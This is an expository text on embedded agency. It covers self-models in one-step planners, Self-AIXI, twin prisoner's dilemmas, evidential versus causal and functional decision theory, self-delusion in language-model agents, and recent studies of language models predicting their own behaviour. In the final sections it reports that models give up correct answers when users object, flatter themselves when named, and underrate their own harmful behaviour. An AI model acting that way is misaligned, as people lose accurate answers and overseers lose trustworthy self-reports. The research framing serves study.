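Suppose that staying on the island gives a reward of 0.5 per step, jumping into the water gives nothing for that step, and swimming across gives 1 from then on. A drowned agent gets nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, jumping and then swimming is worth 0.9, so an agent that plans its whole future will jump. An agent that plans one step ahead relies on its self-model to predict its actions after the jump. If the self-model gives swimming a probability of only 0.3, jumping appears to be worth $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, and the agent stays on the island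 because staying is worth 0.5.

If the agent did jump, it would compare swimming, worth 1, with sinking, worth 0, and it would swim. Its self-model is wrong about this, and because the agent never jumps, it never gets the data that would correct the error. The agent's only false belief is about what it would choose, since it has none about the water, the islands or its strength as a swimmer.

Self-AIXI is supposed to turn one-step planning into long-range planning by learning to predict its own improvements. It can learn this in the situations it encounters, but for situations it doesn't encounter, Catt and colleagues need an extra assumption, which Meulemans and colleagues call the "sensibly off-policy" condition. The condition concerns the gap between the highest value the agent could achieve and the value it would achieve if it behaved as its self-model predicts, both according to its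 own beliefs about percepts. The average gap after whichever next action makes it largest must be less than $1/\gamma$ times the average gap after the actions the agent actually takes.

On the island, if the agent stays, it could still achieve 0.9 by jumping later, but its self-model predicts that it will keep staying and get 0.5, a gap of 0.4. After a jump, it could achieve 1 but predicts 0.3, a gap of 0.7. The second gap is 1.75 times the first, which is more than $1/\gamma$ (about 1.11), so the condition fails.

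To see why the limit is $1/\gamma$, let $\Delta$ be the largest average gap from some step on, and let $\beta$ be an upper limit on how much the agent can still gain by optimising just its next action. The rest of the gap comes from later actions, which count for $\gamma$ times as much. If the gap after any next action is at most $1+\alpha$ times the usual one, then

$$\Delta \le \beta + \gamma(1+\alpha)\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)} .$$

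As the self-model learns to predict the agent's choices, $\beta$ goes to zero, and so does the gap, provided $\gamma(1+\alpha) < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the gap is at most about $18\beta$. If $\gamma(1+\alpha) \geq 1$, the inequality doesn't limit the gap, so one-step planning isn't guaranteed to produce a good policy even when the self-model predicts the agent's actual behaviour perfectly.

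Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds for Self-AIXI except with some exotic sets of hypotheses. Wyeth objects that it "essentially assumes the conclusion", because on the island it amounts to knowing that one would swim despite never having jumped. Meulemans and colleagues have since disproved the conjecture. For any fixed number of planning steps, they construct a computable environment and a prior that weights programs by length, as AIXI's does. The agent has a grain of truth but never learns to act optimally, even by its own beliefs. The proof builds on dogmatic priors and uses a programming language chosen for the purpose, so it shows that some length-weighted priors fail, but not that all of them do.

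Planning further ahead helps. An agent that planned two steps would jump, because its plan would include swimming. A longer crossing, with a chance to sink at every stroke, could still deter it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents whose planning horizon keeps growing don't need the condition, and in the long run do almost as well as they believe they can, but those beliefs may still be wrong. If the agent were wrongly sure that sharks would eat anyone who jumped, it would stay on the island however far ahead it planned.

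An agent that plans ahead also assumes it will carry out its plan. That assumption is right for the swimmer but wrong for the robot in the radioactive room, which should predict its behaviour there and stay out. Wyeth thinks some trade-off between assuming the plan will be followed and predicting one's own behaviour is unavoidable.

Random exploration can correct the self-model without more planning. *A Model-Free Universal AI* shows that with such exploration, Self-AIXI no longer needs the sensibly off-policy condition to do nearly as well as possible. If the agent on the island picks one of its two options at random in 2% of its steps, it jumps by accident about once in a hundred steps. It then has a 99% chance of swimming and a 1% chance of drowning.

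Accidents can have the same effect. Wyeth considers an agent whose chosen action is sometimes replaced by another before it takes effect. If every action always has at least some fixed chance of happening, the agent's estimates of its actions' value become accurate in the long run. The agent at the fork also sometimes turned right by accident, but this only made its estimate worse. Its accidents came with hidden damage to its circuits, whereas in Wyeth's model the chance of a replacement depends only on the history of actions and percepts.

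## Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma: when it is disputed which counterfactual belief is false

The agent on the island was wrong about what it would do in the water, and pushing it in would have exposed the mistake. When two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, no such test settles which counterfactual belief is false. People can agree about the programs, the payoffs and everything that happens in the game, and still disagree about what one player would have received if it had chosen differently.

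In the standard case, the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. It has conclusive proof that the copy runs the same program. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's move, and each cares only about its own reward. Meulemans and colleagues use these rewards for the agent:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
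| The agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 3 | 1 |

### Two ways to compare the moves

Suppose the agent holds the copy's move fixed and thinks the copy will cooperate with probability $q$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cooperate}] = 2q, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{defect}] = 3q + (1-q) = 1 + 2q .$$

Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating for every $q$, so the agent doesn't need to know anything about the copy to choose it. The same argument applies to the copy, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

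Now suppose the agent treats its own move as evidence, and let $p$ be the probability that the copy makes the same move, whichever it is. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cooperate}] = 2p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{defect}] = p + 3(1-p) = 3 - 2p .$$

Cooperating is better if $p$ is above 3/4. For an exact copy, $p$ is 1, so the agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

The game has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Defecting adds 1 to the agent's reward, like taking the visible money, and the copy's cooperation adds 2, like a full closed box. David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) makes this connection by arguing that Newcomb's problem doesn't need a predictor, as long as the contents of the box depend on a process that could serve as a prediction. According to Lewis, the best such process is to put a replica of the chooser in a replica of the situation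 and see what it does, and the other prisoner is such a replica.

### Learning that the other player is a copy

An agent may also have to find out whether the other player is a copy. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two agents play repeated rounds and see each other's moves. They care only about the current round, so neither has reason to cooperate now for a later reward.

Each agent considers two hypotheses. Under the first, which has prior probability $\alpha$, nature drew one deterministic policy at random and gave it to both agents. Under the second, nature drew a separate policy for each agent from the same collection. Each agent is also uncertain about its own policy, and it learns from both agents' moves. In fact the agents are copies with the same prior and the same way of breaking ties, so they always make the same move.

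Let $m(k)$ be the prior probability that a random policy defects for the first $k$ rounds if the other player does too. A shared policy produces $k$ rounds of mutual defection with probability $m(k)$, whereas two separate policies produce them with probability $m(k)^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other player is a copy is then

$$s = \frac{\alpha\, m(k)}{\alpha\, m(k) + (1-\alpha)\, m(k)^2} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\, m(k)} .$$

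Taking its own next move into account doesn't change $s$, because that move is equally likely under both hypotheses. If the other player is a copy, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, so cooperating gains 1. If the policies are separate, cooperating loses 1 whatever the other player does. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore

$$s - (1-s) = 2s - 1 .$$

The agent cooperates once it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy. Substituting the formula for $s$ turns this into $\alpha > (1-\alpha)\,m(k)$, or

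$$\alpha > \frac{m(k)}{1+m(k)} .$$

Suppose that $\alpha = 0.3$, that 60% of the prior weight is on policies that start by defecting, and that 40% is on policies that also defect in the second round.

| Round | $m(k)$ before the round | Chance that the other is a copy | Expected gain from cooperating | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.40 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.42 | −0.17 | Defect |
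| 3 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.03 | Cooperate |

Both agents always cooperate from the third round on. A longer history of matching moves is never more probable than a shorter one, so the chance that the other player is a copy cannot fall again.

Under both hypotheses, neither player's move influences the other's in the same round. The agent's move is informative only because the agent is unsure which policies the players are following, just as the robot's swerve was informative about radiation.

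With a different prior, the same agents never cooperate. If $m(k)$ never falls below 0.25, the threshold for $\alpha$ never falls below 0.2, so an agent with $\alpha = 0.15$ defects forever. It stays at least 59% sure that the other player has a separate policy, which is false. Its forecasts are still excellent, because it comes to expect mutual defection, which is what happens. It earns 1 per round, while each agent in the pair with the higher $\alpha$ earns 2.

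Meulemans and colleagues defend a high $\alpha$ as the simpler assumption, because one program takes fewer bits to describe than two. This is a reason to start with a high $\alpha$, but the agents that defect forever cannot discover that their $\alpha$ was too low.

### Beliefs about a move that never comes

After many rounds of cooperation, the agent is almost certain that both players will cooperate again. In the limit, it gives its own defection a probability of zero, so the probability that the copy would defect if the agent did becomes zero divided by zero. The rules of probability allow any value for this, as they did for the agent certain of going left at the fork.

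Meulemans and colleagues fill the gap with what they call a conditional completion. They take a sequence of beliefs that converges to the agent's final belief, where each belief in the sequence gives every history a positive probability. The question about defecting therefore has a well-defined answer under each of these beliefs, and the limit of those answers completes the final belief.

The result depends on the sequence. In each row of this table, mutual cooperation gets all the remaining probability, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero.

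| Probability that both defect | Probability that only this agent defects | Chance, in the limit, that the copy defects if this agent does | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | 1/2 | 2 |
| $\varepsilon^2$ | $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 3 |

(To make every probability strictly positive, we can replace the zero with something that shrinks much faster than $\varepsilon$.) Cooperating is worth 2 in every row, so the agent has no reason to defect in the first three rows but should defect in the last. All four sequences end in certainty that both players cooperate. While both cooperate, no observation can favour one row over another.

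### Equilibria between similar agents

A subjective Nash equilibrium in a repeated game requires each player to treat the others' current moves as independent of its own. Meulemans and colleagues drop this requirement. A set of policies and beliefs, with a completion for each player's beliefs, is a subjective embedded equilibrium if

- each player's policy is a best response to its own beliefs and their completion, and
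- each player's beliefs give the correct probabilities for the play that actually results.

Mutual cooperation between copies meets both conditions if the players complete their beliefs as in the first row of the table. Mutual defection meets them too, for example if each player expects the other to defect whatever it does itself.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents approach such an equilibrium in repeated games where they know their payoffs and see every move, if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and give every history a positive probability. If the agents must also learn what rewards they get, suitable beliefs can again support any deterministic policies.

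An embedded equilibrium is stricter because the players must answer counterfactual questions in the same way. They share a set of universes they regard as possible and a single probability distribution $q$ over it. Each player uses the true probabilities for moves that actually occur and $q$ for all others, and its policy must be a best response to the resulting beliefs. The distribution might reflect genetic kinship or a designer's decision to train one program against itself.

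Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, because the players can adopt the shared answers as their own beliefs. The converse fails in a game with three moves. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob plays A | Bob plays B | Bob plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays A | 2, 2 | 0, 7 | 0, 7 |
| Ann plays B | 7, 0 | 6, 1 | 1, 6 |
| Ann plays C | 7, 0 | 1, 6 | 6, 1 |

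Both play A. Ann believes that if she switched to B, Bob would switch to C, and that if she switched to C, he would switch to B. Bob believes that if he switched, Ann would switch to the same letter. Each therefore expects a payoff of 1 from switching and prefers the 2 from playing A. Neither ever switches, so this is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

No shared $q$ can support it. If only one player switches, that player gets 7. If both switch, their payoffs add up to 7, so under any shared distribution at least one of them averages 3.5 or more in those cases. At least one player therefore expects a switch to give more than the 2 from staying.

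Kalai and Lehrer could make Ann the shopkeeper's false belief true by replacing Bob with someone who would start a price war. Here Ann's and Bob's beliefs can't both be true, because they concern the same pair of moves and one requires the moves to be different while the other requires them to be the same. Meulemans and colleagues show that this problem disappears if all the agents have the same overall beliefs, and that their play then approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. The copies in the learning example meet this condition.

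These equilibria build on the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria, in which there is one joint distribution over everybody's moves and each player conditions it on its own move. They differ from the more familiar correlated equilibrium, where players follow a common signal, as drivers follow traffic lights. A driver who considers running a red light does not expect the other drivers to change what they do, whereas a player in an embedded equilibrium may expect its copy to deviate along with it.

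### Cooperating because of a false belief about causes

A dualistic agent can reach the same cooperation by mistaking how the game works. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, the agent receives the other player's move and its own reward as a percept. It considers many environments that might produce this percept, but does not consider whether it has a copy. Most of these environments contain an opponent with some fixed policy. One copies the agent's move and returns it as the other player's.

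Suppose the copying environment has prior weight $\alpha$. It assigns probability 1 to every matching move, while a random opponent produces a run of $k$ mutual defections with probability $m(k)$. After such a run, the copying environment's weight is again $\alpha/(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m(k))$. With the earlier numbers, two such agents also defect twice and then cooperate forever.

The embedded agent thinks its cooperation is a sign that its copy will cooperate, while the dualistic agent thinks its cooperation makes the other player cooperate. The dualistic agent's belief is false because the players choose separately. A designer could show this by changing one agent's move after both had chosen, and the other's move would stay the same. In ordinary play the two moves always match, so the dualistic agent never discovers its error. It also earns more than it would if it correctly believed that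 its move had no effect on the other player and held that player's move fixed.

Meulemans and colleagues consider it harder to justify a high weight for the copying environment than for two identical agents. But a program that repeats the agent's move can also be very short, so simplicity may support the false explanation as well.

### Is the cooperator mistaken?

Causal decision theorists think that the embedded agent makes a mistake too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one. The agent's move and its copy's move are evidence about each other, but neither causes the other. In *Causal decision theory*, Joyce (2016) gives the standard argument that the agent's choice won't affect its copy's and that defecting is better whichever move the copy makes.

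*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) puts the argument in a causal diagram. The players' decisions have common causes, such as a decision theory course that both took in college. A causal agent cuts the links from these causes to its own decision. An evidential agent keeps those links, but it can't decide until it has explicit probabilities for the common causes.

On the causal view, a cooperator that believes "if I defected, my copy would defect too" is wrong. The copy would have cooperated anyway, and the agent would have received 3 instead of 2.

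Meulemans and colleagues reply that intervention is the right model for an agent that stands outside the system it acts on, but an embedded agent deliberates inside the universe, and nothing outside sets its action. If it removes the links between its choice and the causes of that choice, it discards information about its copy. It then defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1 instead of 2.

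Leslie (1991) goes further and says that the agent "quasi-causes" its double's action. He imagines a universe whose two halves match, so that a person in one half has a double in the other who does whatever he does. The person can kill a bird in the other half by throwing a stone at the corresponding bird in his own. Leslie accepts that this isn't true causation, but considers it just as good for getting things done.

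The higher payoffs of cooperators don't settle the dispute. *Newcomb University* raises the same issue with an agent named Causey, who repeatedly chooses an electric shock over a worse one. Causal theorists can answer that only shocks were available to someone like Causey, so choosing the milder one is no embarrassment. Likewise, a causal agent whose copy will defect can get only 1 or 0, and it takes the 1. Causal theorists can also agree that an agent would do better to become a different sort of agent beforehand. Their opponents say that the 2 each agent gets when both cooperate was also available.

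In *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, Frahm (2016) questions the usual practice of holding the other players' strategies fixed. No strategy is fixed until the players have chosen, so he asks why a player who is still deliberating should treat the others as if they had already finished. He regards the independence of the players' choices as an assumption that may not hold in a particular game, and he can explain both cooperation and defection in the prisoner's dilemma by varying what the players believe about each other's responses.

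A causal theorist can accept Frahm's point about timing. The copy may still be deliberating, and its move may be unknown, but the move is fixed in the sense that nothing the agent does will influence it. Frahm's objection therefore works only if some connection other than causal influence matters to the choice.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes such a connection. A functional agent asks which output of its decision procedure, rather than which act, would lead to the best outcome. The copy runs the same procedure, so both players get 2 if the output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect".

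The functional agent still intervenes, but on its decision rule instead of its act. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) writes the value of a rule $\tilde d$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde D = \tilde d)\right],$$

where $\tilde D$ is the part of the diagram that represents the rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule influences both the agent's act and the prediction, so changing the rule changes both.

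An ordinary causal diagram doesn't give this result for two copies. The same factory may have made both agents, but neither agent's rule caused the other's. Changing one rule therefore leaves the other unchanged, and defecting looks better again. To make the functional agent cooperate, the diagram has to represent the copy's rule as a logical consequence of the agent's own. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* concludes that this requires something like a formal theory of logical causality. The agents in the five-and-ten problem also lacked such a theory.

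The gap is more obvious when the players are similar but not identical. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two players whose decisions are 80% correlated. When a functional agent supposes that its procedure returns "cooperate", it gives the other player an 80% chance of cooperating too. With the rewards used here, and the same chance of a match if it defects, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. Against a player that doesn't share its procedure, such as a causal agent, the functional agent defects. But the calculation assumes the 80% figure, and to derive it the agent would need to know how a slightly different program would respond if the agent's own program returned something else.

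Meulemans and colleagues want to keep the cooperation without using logical counterfactuals. Their agent is uncertain which program it is running, so it can treat each move as evidence about its universe and never has to suppose that a known program returns something other than its actual output. But this works only while the agent remains uncertain. If it became sure of its program and its move, it would have to rely on a completion, and whether it cooperates would again depend on which row of the table is chosen.

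### What else changes

A designer can rerun the game with a program that always defects, as she could for other decision problems, but here she has to choose whether the program replaces one copy or both.

| Programs the designer replaces | Reward to the agent that now defects | Change from mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Only this agent's | 3 | Gains 1 |
| Both agents' | 1 | Loses 1 |

Everyone in the dispute can accept both results. They disagree about which one describes what would have happened if this agent had defected.

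Random exploration has the same problem. Suppose two cooperating copies occasionally defect as an experiment. If they use separate random numbers, an agent that defects will usually record a reward of 3, because the other cooperated. If they use the same random numbers, they will defect together and record 1. Both records are accurate, and the difference comes entirely from how the designer set up the random numbers.

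Meulemans and colleagues accept that evaluating a counterfactual requires an assumption about what else changes. Game theory usually assumes that the other players' policies stay the same. An embedded equilibrium uses the shared distribution $q$ instead, and different choices of $q$ can support either cooperation or defection. The players agree on a method for answering counterfactual questions, but this doesn't prove that the method is right, so Meulemans and colleagues describe equilibria of this kind, including Nash equilibrium, as "common knowledge" rather than using the usual term "objective".

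Demski and Garrabrant describe the same choice as where an agent draws the boundary around itself. Two robots with the same code and experiences can each think they control only their own body or both bodies. If the boundary encloses one robot, a robot that cooperates is wrong to think it would have got 1 by defecting. If the boundary encloses both, a robot that defects is wrong to think it would have got 0 by cooperating.

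## Language models as agents: mistaking one's own actions for evidence

The copies in the prisoner's dilemma treated their own moves as evidence about each other. They had some reason to, because the same program produced both moves. An agent built from a language model can make this kind of inference even when nothing connects its action to the fact it infers.

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Developers train it on a huge collection of text, and the same method works for other recorded sequences, such as chess games or a driver's steering. To turn such a predictor into an agent, we let it predict what a capable person would do next, draw an action at random according to the predicted probabilities, and carry it out. We then add the action and its result to the history and repeat. A model that predicts a grandmaster's moves can play chess this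 way.

This agent has a self-model from the start, because it chooses its actions using the same probabilities with which it predicts them. If it predicts an action with 30% probability, it takes that action 30% of the time. Like the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues, it predicts actions and percepts as one sequence. But it learned to do this from recordings of people's actions, and those people often knew things that the recordings don't include.

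### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the resulting error with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box he opened and what he found, but not what he knew. A model that learns from them correctly gives each box a probability of 1/2 and, once the expert has opened one, correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

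Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so in effect it tosses a coin and opens, say, box 1. It again predicts a prize with certainty, because the prize was there every time the expert opened box 1. But the model will find a frog half the time. With $\theta$ for the box that holds the prize and $a$ for the box the model opens,

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a=1) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a=1)\,P(\theta \mid a=1) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1,$$

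$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a=1)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a=1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12 .$$

When the model conditions on its own action, it changes its belief about where the prize is, as if the expert had opened the box. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. Treating the action as an intervention correctly leaves that belief unchanged.

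People who disagree about the kitten or the two copies can agree about this case. If the model opened a thousand boxes, it would find about five hundred prizes, so a conditional probability estimated from its own choices would also be 1/2. The recordings give a correct conditional probability, but for a different chooser.

### A machine that looks better when it fails

Ortega and colleagues also consider five slot machines. The best one pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best but is a little careless, so he picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model of this expert starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. It then picks a machine $a$ itself and sees the result $o$. With $\theta$ for the best machine, its new belief in each $\theta$ is proportional to one of two products:

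$$\text{conditioning: } P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta); \qquad \text{intervention: } P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

Intervention drops the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, which treats the choice as a hint from someone who knows.

| Belief that the chosen machine is the best | Before the pull | If the pull pays nothing | If the pull pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
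| Intervention | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

The expert is six times as likely to pick a machine if it is the best one than if some other machine is. A pull is a third as likely to pay nothing on the best machine as on any other. When the model conditions on its own choices, each failed pull therefore doubles (6 × 1/3) the odds of the chosen machine against every other machine. The gambler with two machines kept a false belief because she never pulled the second one, but this model can become more confident that a bad machine is the best each time it pulls that machine and gets nothing.

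Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. Under conditioning, the agent settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those, it chose the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid only five times. Under intervention, which here amounts to Thompson sampling, the agent chose the best machine in at least eight of the last ten rounds of every run. These six runs are only an illustration, but they are consistent with the formulas.

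Ordinary reinforcement learners don't make this mistake, because they treat an action as an input to their model of the environment and give it no probability, so it cannot serve as evidence. The problem arises for agents that also have beliefs about their own actions. The cleaning robot was right to treat a swerve as a sign of radiation, because radiation affected its circuits. But the location of the prize has no effect on the model's coin toss, so the toss is not evidence of where the prize is.

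As with the agent at the fork, intervention requires a causal model that isn't in the records. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the recordings would look the same, but a model that opened box 1 would be right to expect the prize there.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ordinary text. A language model has to name the author of a research paper but lacks the information, so it guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text the model continues. People who name an author have usually looked it up, so the model goes on as if Maxwell were the author and repeats the claim later. The model would not have had to guess if the text had contained the real author's name. Ortega and colleagues accordingly expect little harm where the observations already reveal most of what the original actor knew.

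### Expecting a weaker player to take over

An agent's moves can also be evidence about who is playing. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. The best plan is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose every card at random. To make it play well, we tell it that the game ends in a win and let it predict the moves. This is a common way to get skilled play from recordings of mixed quality. Among random players, those who start with a diamond win 1/4 of the time, because they still need two more diamonds, and those who start with a heart win 1/2 of the time. Therefore

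$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13 .$$

The agent starts with a heart two times out of three. But if it started with a diamond, it would win every time, because among players who start with a diamond and win, the next two cards are always diamonds. The agent chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the other two. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, since the predictor's forecast of the later moves doesn't match the policy that will make them. This mismatch makes agents too cautious about plans that need several good moves in a row.

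The swimmer on the island made a similar mistake when it expected to sink. Its self-model was wrong because it had never been in the water, whereas the card player's self-model accurately describes other players, not the card player.

### Why more recordings don't help

A model trained on a million recordings of the expert opening boxes will still predict a prize with certainty, and a million more random card games will only bring the estimate for that game closer to exactly 1/3. Both predictions are already correct for the people in the recordings, so a larger model has no error to remove. Ortega and colleagues point out that the difficulty would remain even if the recordings contained every possible sequence, because the expert's knowledge influenced which sequences occurred.

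Counterfactual teaching is a proposed remedy for cases where the expert is available during training. The model picks an action, which takes effect. The expert then reveals what he would have done at that point, and training adjusts the model towards the expert's action. Because the history now contains the model's own choices, the model learns that they carry no hidden information. This is impossible with recordings alone, because they don't show how the expert would have continued after an action he didn't take.

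Douglas and colleagues show that an agent doesn't need the expert if it learns from its own games. In the card game, the agent plays many games, learns to predict the ones it won, and then repeats the process. It always wins when it starts with a diamond and wins half the time when it starts with a heart, so each round of training doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond.

| Rounds of retraining | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
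|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 4 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

They prove that this procedure converges to an optimal policy in any game of fixed length that has finitely many situations and moves and ends in a win or a loss. The proof requires the starting policy to give every move a positive probability in every situation. If nobody in the recordings ever started with a diamond, the agent would never do so either, and retraining would not teach it what happens after that move, just as the gambler who stays with the safe machine never learns about the other one.

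Douglas and colleagues also ran two experiments with small models. The first used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct position in every game, and the last five varied. The model learned from recordings of experts who always knew the full combination, so it learned that a lock is open once someone has set the last switches. The researchers then let the model play, marked the games in which the lock stayed shut as failures, and trained it on the results. Their measure of delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model had mainly learned that its guesses could be wrong. It still had to guess the last five switches, so its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random play succeeded in 0.05% of games.

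In the second experiment, a model learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and then played against a random opponent, with a win counting 1 and a draw 0.5. When it played to win and moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. Douglas and colleagues also measured the mismatch, as the difference between the moves the model predicts for a game that ends in a win and those it predicts for any game. The mismatch fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the mismatch disappears in the limit. But the experiment is better evidence for the claim that play improves than for the explanation of why it does.

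Training an agent on its own output helps only if the data also records what really happened. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model will confirm its delusions if it only adds its own text to its training data. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to turn language models into assistants, supplies feedback on the model's own output. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason it works, but they did not test any language models.

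The nearest evidence from language models concerns how a model's apparent past mistakes affect its later answers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. The models then received one word per turn and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with made-up ones, controlling what share were wrong. The more errors there were in what looked like a model's own past answers, the more errors it made at turn 100. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason at length before answering were unaffected.

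Sinha and colleagues suspect that a model trained to continue text will follow a text full of errors with more errors. This resembles the card player who expects a weak player to make the next move, although they did not set out to test that theory. The problem also depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter that models only had to raise by 1 each turn stayed accurate in conditions where the running total did not.

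### Do language models know what they would do?

Predicting the next word doesn't require a language model to know how it would behave in a situation that someone describes to it. Early studies disagreed about whether models know this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Laine and colleagues found models barely better than chance at predicting which of two rules they would follow. Binder and colleagues then found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a different model trained to predict the first model's behaviour. Critics replied that models predict similar models well, and that each model is most similar to itself.

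The broadest recent test, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), covers nine sets of behavioural tests and nine models from six laboratories, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning. One set measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, with a separate rate for each school or university subject. The models had to predict their own rates of such behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship.

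| What the model sees | Correlation when it predicts its own behaviour | Correlation when it predicts "capable AI agents in general" |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Models did no better when the question was about themselves. When models saw the exact questions, the other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35). Naming the model in the question mostly made the answer more flattering. On harmful behaviours, models that saw only a description estimated their own rates to be 0.15 lower than those of AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never give in to an objection in any subject. The most advanced models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the uncertainty is too large to rule out a small improvement.

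Models behaved nearly alike on the tests of general ability, so there was little specific to each model to predict, which might explain the low correlations there. But predictions were also poor on tests of whether agents follow a company's rules, where almost all of the reliable variation was specific to each model.

Another experiment asked models what they would have answered without a piece of information. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They could check the answers exactly by giving a fresh copy of the model the same case without those details. They measured the gap on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 1 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7.

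| Average distance from the answer the model gives without the details | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Details included, no further instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

When both models, which are now old, were asked to answer as if they had not seen the details, their answers moved further from the ones they give when they really haven't seen them. Christian and Mazor then gave each model the answer of a copy that had not seen the details, and the models mostly adopted it. Demski and Garrabrant's designer could rerun a decision problem, but the agent inside it could not. A language model with access to a copy of itself can rerun the question too, if the question is about its own answers.

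### Results that favour the models

Training a model to predict its own behaviour improves its predictions, but it can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour and found that the models' self-descriptions then partly reflected how they had behaved before the training. An agent has the same difficulty if adding its own policy to its hypotheses changes that policy.

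*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found conditions under which a model's description of its own behaviour stays accurate as that behaviour changes. The researchers gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. The target descriptions were based on the model's behaviour before training. A second part of the training kept its answers close to the original ones, but they still shifted somewhat, so the researchers could test whether the model would describe its old behaviour, as the training data did, or its new behaviour. Where the two differed, its description matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements that depended on whether the user told the story in the first person, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role.

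The model also learned new answers to nonsense questions. Without any training in explaining these answers, it correctly described how the hint affected them in 90.5% of cases. When Guo and colleagues copied internal activity from one run into another, the answer and the description tended to shift together, which suggests that they rely on some of the same computation. However, the effect reversed when the training did nothing to keep the answers stable. Each model also learned only one narrow kind of question.

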